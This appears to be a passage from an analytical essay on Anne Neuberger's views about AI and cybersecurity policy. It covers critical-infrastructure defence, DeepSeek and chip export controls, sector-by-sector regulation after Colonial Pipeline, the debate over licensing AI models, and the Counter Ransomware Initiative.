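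In the essay, Neuberger blames Congress, which is reluctant to approve the necessary powers and spending, and companies that resist costly requirements. On the podcast, she said chief executives had told her that their own government should pay for security because they were up against a foreign government. She replied that companies are responsible for a certain level of security and that the government could pay for protection beyond it. She thinks AI makes the dispute over who pays easier to settle because it lowers the total cost.

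Her latest plan, which a16z published on 12 November 2026, starts with simpler measures. It still focuses on a few hundred operators in power, banking and payments, water, communications and hospitals, and on the suppliers they share. Company chiefs would commit to taking control systems off the open internet and to showing that essential services could run by hand for 72 hours, according to EconoTimes' *Andreessen Horowitz proposes AI cyber defense for critical US operators*. If old equipment can't take a software update, AI would suggest another protection, such as a new firewall rule. The sectors would hold a joint exercise within three to six months. Digital twins, for testing fixes before operators apply them, would come in a later phase.

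I would call this order better if it didn't leave operators to make their early choices without the ranking of flaws that the digital twins were meant to provide.

A plant that can run by hand for three days is much harder to hold hostage, whichever flaw the intruder used. Small towns remain mostly outside the plan's first tier, but larger operators would help smaller ones meet the targets. In October 2026 Neuberger also launched a nonprofit to give public institutions AI and security tools, training and hands-on support (Neuberger, 2026, *Introducing Securing America's Infrastructure Foundation*).

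### DeepSeek, chips and data

Neuberger began to set out her views on the wider competition in AI publicly just after she left office. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model that it said was built with far fewer specialised chips than its American rivals used, and US technology shares fell sharply. The Biden administration had restricted China's access to advanced chips, so the release raised the question of whether the controls had backfired.

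She thought the export controls had slowed China down but also pushed it to innovate. In PBS's *What Does China's DeepSeek AI Mean For U.S. National Security?* (2025), she noted that DeepSeek's chief executive had called the controls a challenge. The company responded by making its hardware, algorithms and model design work together more efficiently. When the interviewer suggested that this made the controls a bad idea, she answered that computing power matters but isn't everything.

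Her two claims are compatible, since a shortage can make a company more efficient and still leave it behind where it would otherwise have been. But she gave no estimate of either effect, and she was defending the policy of an administration she had just left. In October 2026, Epoch AI measured a lag of about half a year in cyber capability, which fits her view but can't show how much of the lag is due to the controls.

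She wanted more attention paid to training data. Chinese-made cameras around the world supply images for training facial recognition, and she told The Record that this was part of what made China so capable in AI. She had made the same point while in office, at *Future Wars*, a Council on Foreign Relations panel in July 2024. Raj Shah, an investor who had run the Pentagon's innovation unit, pointed out on that panel that China's access to data had not made it dominant in generative AI. Camera images are valuable for surveillance and can expose American intelligence officers abroad, but they do little to help a model write code.

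### Protecting American models

Neuberger has said much less about how to keep American AI out of Chinese hands. In office she briefed companies on security and insider threats, which bear on the theft of model weights. But a competitor can also copy a model without breaking into a server, by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. Neuberger told PBS that some people believed DeepSeek had used American models this way, but did not say whether she believed it herself. She also said that US policy should protect valuable datasets, but did not explain how a company should tell such a competitor from an ordinary customer.

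On tampering, she told the 2024 panel that officials were working on rules AI models would have to meet before being used in critical infrastructure, and that models had to withstand attacks. She later singled out models that might one day control large numbers of drones or unmanned ships as needing protection. In these remarks she identifies the main dangers but doesn't set out a plan for dealing with them.

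### Winning by adoption

By 2026 Neuberger was arguing that the AI race depends on whose technology the world chooses to use, as well as on who builds the best model. In her statement on joining a16z that June, she warned that people were increasingly adopting Chinese open models, though she acknowledged that their exact share is hard to measure. She wrote that American allies want joint ventures and shared production, beyond just buying American products. Her example was a visit to Japan, where a16z had discussed partnerships in AI, cybersecurity and unmanned ships.

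More foreign customers for American AI would also benefit a16z, whether or not they made anyone safer. a16z says her team advises the companies it invests in on foreign policy and regulation, and Axios notes the growing role of sovereign wealth funds as investors in venture funds and alongside them. But she had the core of the idea before she had a financial interest in it. In January 2025, seven months before she became an adviser at a16z, she told PBS that the United States needed the cheapest AI to deploy as well as the best, and that cheap open models attract developers who build on them.

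Her case is weaker where it moves from adoption to security. Wide adoption may bring income and influence, but someone still has to secure the systems. CSIS's *Technology Is Security*, the announcement of a September 2026 event, billed her as arguing that technology leadership is security. Yet she opens her Foreign Affairs essay by observing that American companies lead the world in software, cloud services, AI and security products, and that Chinese hackers still got into the country's telephone networks.

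### AI in a military crisis

Neuberger expects both countries to use AI in any conflict in the South China Sea, for example to identify ships and judge whether a group of them is preparing to attack. She told PBS that American policy was for AI to inform human decisions and make them faster. Asked whether keeping a human in the loop would put the United States at a disadvantage, she talked about AI's precision and did not answer directly. According to the Chicago Council's summary, in 2026 she wanted the armed forces to update their doctrine on autonomy and human control before a disaster forced them to.

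That summary doesn't mention a military hotline with China, but American doctrine alone can't remove the danger she describes. CNAS (2026), a Washington security institute, asks what would happen if an AI system launched a cyberattack on the wrong target, or if one country's drone ship collided with another's. It wants the two governments to talk so they can tell accidents from deliberate attacks. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in May 2026 that the two governments had agreed to keep discussing whether to set joint limits on AI, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Hegseth*. In her essay, Neuberger calls diplomacy a weak tool in cyberwarfare because China can deny its attacks. That objection is weaker for accidents, which both sides would have good reason to explain quickly.

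## How does she think AI should be regulated, at home and between countries?

Neuberger wants regulators to update each industry's existing safety rules to cover AI, and would turn to new legislation only where those rules fall short. The idea comes from the measures her team pushed through after the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline. Between countries, her model is the Counter Ransomware Initiative (CRI), which she set up the same year.

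### After Colonial Pipeline

The attack, by criminals based in Russia, led Colonial to shut down its pipeline in May 2021, and drivers along the East Coast queued for petrol. Biden asked what cybersecurity requirements the company had to meet. Neuberger recalled in October 2023, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Countering the Ransomware Threat With Anne Neuberger*, that there were none because the government had relied on voluntary cooperation.

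Congress had failed to pass a general cybersecurity law in the previous decade, so Neuberger's team searched existing rules. In nearly every sector they found old safety regulations that a regulator could reinterpret for digital systems, she told The Chuck Toddcast. Her principle was that "cybersecurity is safety", so the agency that already regulated a sector's safety would regulate its cybersecurity too. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took on pipelines, railways and aviation, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took on water.

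Her favourite example is the railway signal. When signals were mechanical, safety rules required railways to secure the signal box and control who held the key. Digital signalling systems need equivalent protection, so the updated rules called for monitoring them and for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

The railways resisted at first, and Neuberger blamed her own side for not involving them. The White House then invited the country's 57 railway chief executives to briefings on the threat and discussed with them which measures justified their cost. The plan was to raise security in steps. In its October 2022 directive, TSA (2022) set goals and let each railway propose how to meet them, subject to its approval. Railways had to control access, monitor their critical systems, install patches according to risk, and make sure trains could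 keep running safely if hackers got into the office network.

The signal box illustrates the idea well, but TSA didn't need to read cybersecurity into a rule about keys. It already had statutory authority to issue security directives without public notice or comment, according to GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Such directives are meant to be temporary. TSA proposed a permanent rule for about 293 pipeline, rail and bus operators in November 2024 but has still not finalised it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*.

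### What happened to the water rules

In May 2026 Neuberger listed water among the sectors where this approach had worked, but nine months earlier she had written in Foreign Affairs that the water mandates "were paused after several states challenged their legality". The legal record supports the earlier account, though "paused" understates what happened to the mandates.

The EPA's attempt was the clearest example of her method. States already inspected water systems' treatment equipment and operations every three years. In March 2023 the EPA declared that existing regulations also required those inspections to cover the cybersecurity of control systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two associations of water suppliers joined them. The states argued that the EPA had exceeded its powers because Congress had limited cybersecurity requirements to large systems, according to Regulatory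 Oversight's *EPA Withdraws Cybersecurity Rule for Public Water Systems* (2023). Iowa also objected to the cost for small towns, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Bird Glad Biden Administration Withdraws Water Rule* (2023).

A federal appeals court suspended the EPA's memorandum on 12 July 2023. The agency withdrew it on 11 October and informed the states in *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023* (Fox, 2023). The challengers dropped their suits, and no court ever decided who was right, although Neuberger said that month that a court had "struck down" the rule. She promised to ask Congress for the missing powers. In 2026, GAO reported that the EPA had since found significant limits in its own authority.

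The remaining rules are weak. Water systems serving more than 3,300 people must assess their own risks and certify to the EPA that they have done so. In 2024 the EPA said that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating these basic requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026). Smaller systems, which are exempt, make up 81% of the systems that supply homes year-round but serve only 7% of those systems' customers.

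Water systems in at least seven states were reportedly hit by cyberattacks in July 2026. Nobody can say whether the inspections would have prevented them. Several water associations now support an independent body, like the one for the electricity grid, to write security standards under EPA oversight. The Trump White House instead presents a partnership in Texas as its national blueprint, according to Geller (2026), in *White House sees water cybersecurity partnership in Texas as national blueprint*.

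Neuberger's method therefore depends on how much power the old law gives the regulator. The TSA's statute was broad enough for railways, but the EPA's may not have been broad enough for water. Any regulator that stretches an old rule to cover AI can expect a similar lawsuit.

### From signal boxes to AI models

Neuberger's main example for AI is a bank that uses a model to decide who gets a loan. Lending rules already cover the data behind such decisions and require the bank to explain them. A regulator would check whether those rules still work when a model makes the recommendation, and update them if they don't. She would have regulators do this in every sector, because many lack rules like those for lending.

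She also says developers should be open about the data they use to train models, and policymakers should ask what "delta harm" a model brings, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do. In her view, the government should state clearly where the risk to national security is significant, because private companies now build the technology and have commercial reasons to release it.

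The loan example suits her approach because there is a bank to inspect and a regulator that knows banking. Suppose someone uses the same model to find a way into a hospital's network. The attacker won't comply with health regulations, and no old safety rule covers the developer. Training data also reveal little about this danger, since a model can learn to attack software from ordinary code, so someone has to test what the model can do.

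The added harm is also hard to measure. If regulators compare each new model with the last one, each increase in harm may look small even as the total grows large. If they compare it with what attackers could do before AI, almost any capable model looks dangerous. Neuberger hasn't said which comparison she would use, or how much added harm would justify a restriction.

She also wants governments to act faster and correct themselves later. In early 2025 she told The Record that officials should try a policy, explain it, pause to see what they have learned and then move on. This makes sense for rules, which a regulator can revise, but it is riskier for releasing open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

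### An "FDA for AI models"

Chuck Todd, the podcast's host, asked Neuberger why the government shouldn't approve AI models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. She replied that a drug takes a long time to develop and test, whereas a model changes continuously. She added that regulation is often slow to adapt, and repeated her criticism of the European Union.

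Her objection holds against an approval process that takes years, but it is weaker against approval in general, because developers release models in distinct versions and already test them before release. A regulator could review each major version and require another review only after substantial changes. The lack of an agreed test is a bigger problem. A drug trial tests whether one medicine helps patients with one disease, while a general model has countless uses, and its users keep finding new ones.

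The best argument for approval is that the developer gains from releasing a model while other people bear much of the risk. When Anthropic limited access to Mythos, it decided for itself whether the world's defences were ready, and as Todd pointed out, no law would have stopped it from releasing the model to everyone. Neuberger said that government typically makes the decision when commercial value conflicts with national security. To do that for AI models, it needs some way to block a release.

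Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such a power in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His plan for the leading developers includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause.

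Amodei's plan largely addresses Neuberger's point about continuous change, since evaluators inside a company can follow a model as it develops. It also covers more than drug approval does, because some dangers could arise before a model goes on sale. But it would do nothing about a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, and Anthropic could comply more easily than a small rival. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Neuberger gave her answer on the FDA six months before Amodei published the plan, so she was not responding to it.

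### Did a16z change her views?

Sacks's complaint is also central to the policy views of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the firm she joined. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), its founders called bad government policy the "#1 threat" to technology startups and argued that large companies use regulation to keep new ones out. In support of this view, the firm helped launch a $100 million political fund and successfully pushed for an executive order against state AI laws, according to *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), a report from The Midas Project, which is sharply critical of the firm.

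Neuberger had doubts about regulating models before she became an adviser to a16z. On 30 January 2025, some seven months before she took that role, PBS asked her whether the United States should regulate open and closed models. She said that this "becomes a whack-a-mole", because something else pops up as soon as the government regulates one thing. But she also warned in the interview that open models could put powerful capabilities in the hands of criminals who attack hospitals.

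She sounded different in 2023, when she called EO 14110 "a bridge to regulation". The PBS interview took place less than two weeks after she left the White House, which suggests leaving government influenced the change more than a16z did. She also has not adopted all of the firm's positions. While advising it in 2026, she still defended mandatory security rules for private infrastructure and asked for openness about training data, which AI developers have commercial reasons to resist.

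Her approach suits a16z, because rules about how AI is used fall mainly on the businesses using it, such as banks and railways, while rules about models fall on the kind of company a16z funds. That is a reason to examine her arguments closely, but she was making the main one before the firm started paying her.

### The Counter Ransomware Initiative

When Todd asked about AI governance between countries, Neuberger offered the CRI as a possible template. She had built it around crime so that more governments would join. Some countries would stay out of a partnership against China or Iran, but ransomware threatened everyone. Costa Rica, Colombia and Albania joined after cyberattacks disabled their governments' systems for weeks.

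Members share warnings about attacks. If a gang uses a new technique against a British hospital, other governments can tell their own hospitals what to look for. The Counter Ransomware Initiative (2023) announced two platforms for sharing information, one from Lithuania and one from Israel and the United Arab Emirates, and a project to use AI against ransomware. Members also promised to help one another recover from attacks on vital services.

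They also target the gangs' money. Gangs usually demand cryptocurrency, which they can move outside the banking system, but many transfers leave a public record that investigators can follow. The US Treasury pledged to share information about the digital wallets that gangs use, so that other countries could have the funds blocked. More experienced members trained others to trace payments. Countries that don't enforce the rules against money laundering risk being put on an international "grey list", which makes others wary of doing business with them.

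Neuberger says officials also extended old rules from banks to cryptocurrency. Her examples include the American sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' funds to make them harder to trace. But as with water, the old law was narrower than officials had hoped. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

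In 2023, all 50 members at the time endorsed a statement that institutions under their national governments should not pay ransoms, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Companies could still pay, and it seems many towns and states could too, including some that had already paid millions of dollars.

Sources disagree about the CRI's size mainly because it kept growing:

- It had just over 30 founding members in 2021, according to Teo (2025), in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the 5th International Counter Ransomware Initiative*.
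- The Counter Ransomware Initiative (2022) listed 37 members that November, and the Counter Ransomware Initiative (2024) had 68 in October 2024.
- Neuberger's figure of 71 dates from early 2025.
- The Counter Ransomware Initiative's *Our Shared Vision and Commitment* (2025) gives 74 in October of that year, and IST (2025), an American policy institute, gives 76 in December.

The total was still 76 in November 2026, including organisations such as Interpol and the Council of Europe, so the "eighty countries" she mentioned that May was too high.

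### The ban on ransom payments

Neuberger wanted to go further at home and ban ransom payments. Under the plan she described in 2026, the government would have announced the ban six months before it took effect. A victim could still have asked the Justice Department for permission to pay in a national security emergency, and a hospital might have received it.

She reasoned that a payment may be the quickest way out for one victim but finances attacks on others. The six months' notice would have pushed companies to make backups and encrypt their data, so they could recover without paying and would have less to fear from blackmail. Ransom negotiators had also told her that companies with offline backups recovered faster than those that paid, partly because the criminals' decryption software doesn't always work.

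Officials first rejected a ban on ransom payments because companies weren't ready for it. By October 2023 they were debating it again, but the administration never adopted one. The main objection is that a company without good backups might go bankrupt, or a hospital might have to turn patients away, before a ban had reduced attacks. Some victims would probably pay in secret, leaving the police with even less information.

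The United States has instead chosen to require reports. A 2022 law calls for operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The rule that would put the law's requirements into effect missed its legal deadline, and important details were still uncertain in late September 2026, as Poireault (2026) reported in Infosecurity Magazine.

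### Has the initiative reduced ransomware?

There is little sign that the International Counter Ransomware Initiative (CRI) has worked. In 2023 Neuberger suggested judging it by how quickly members recovered from attacks, how much information they shared and how much they helped weaker members. Only recovery speed measures a result, and the CRI's joint statements give no figures for it. A year later officials acknowledged that the number of attacks was still rising, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In her 2025 lecture at Stanford FSI, Neuberger said that many gangs rebrand after a police crackdown.

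Attacks might have risen faster without the CRI, but nobody has good enough data to tell. The size of the problem is also unclear. In 2023, Neuberger said ransomware had cost $8.7 trillion the previous year, more than 8% of the world's economic output. That is far too much for ransomware alone, so the figure probably covers all cybercrime.

The initiative has also lost momentum. In Foreign Policy's *Cyberdefense Enters a Dangerous New Phase* (2026), the head of Singapore's cybersecurity agency said that almost no US officials attended the October 2025 summit there. *Is the Counter Ransomware Initiative Keeping Up With Ransomware?* (Pundyk, Kim and Pérez-Alonso, 2026) reports that the next summit, in October 2026, ended without a joint statement. A partnership that depends on one government's enthusiasm can fade when that government changes, and so could an AI partnership built the same way.

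### How well the template fits AI

The CRI is a good model for dealing with criminals who use AI. Even without a treaty, governments could warn one another about AI-enabled attacks and help poorer countries defend themselves. They could also start with promises about their own conduct, as they did with ransoms.

The CRI is a much worse model for relations between the United States and China. Its members could agree that ransomware was bad and work around Russia, which sheltered many of the gangs, but an agreement on military AI would be of little use without China. Both governments also want the technology for their own forces, and investigators would have nothing like a ransom payment to trace and block.

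Neuberger recognises part of this difference. She sees drug discovery as a field where countries should advance "arm in arm", and military and intelligence uses as a real race. She also rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons, because governments developed those under strict rules, while private companies have made AI widely available. Her approach to military AI is closer to Cold War diplomacy than to the CRI, because she wants the two powers to discuss how they will use it and to have a reliable way to clear up misunderstandings, such as the hotline they lack.

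### Rules for the government's own AI

Neuberger is more specific about how American intelligence agencies and the armed forces should use AI. In "Spy vs. AI", a Foreign Affairs article from January 2025, she argued that the United States should be first to benefit from AI, first to protect itself against enemies who use it, and first to use it in line with democratic laws and values. She told PBS that the last of these requires agencies to explain publicly how they use AI, keep a human involved in certain decisions, check their data, and protect privacy and civil liberties from the moment they create a dataset. She accepts that this may make the United States slower than China.

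She draws these conditions from her years at the NSA after the Snowden leaks, when she flew back and forth between Washington and Silicon Valley. Her colleagues couldn't understand why people didn't trust them, while technology companies doubted that the agency respected their values. She concluded that technology had moved faster than both the law and the government's explanations of its own actions. In May 2026 she said that relations between the government and the AI companies had reached a similar point.

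Openness will be the hardest condition to meet. An agency can publish its general rules for AI, but if it explains exactly how a model finds hidden missile launchers, the other side will hide them differently. The public would have to take much of the agency's account on trust, and the NSA lost the public's trust in 2013. Neuberger didn't say in the interview who outside the agencies would check that they met her conditions. Without an independent inspector who can see the classified systems, the public couldn't know whether they did.
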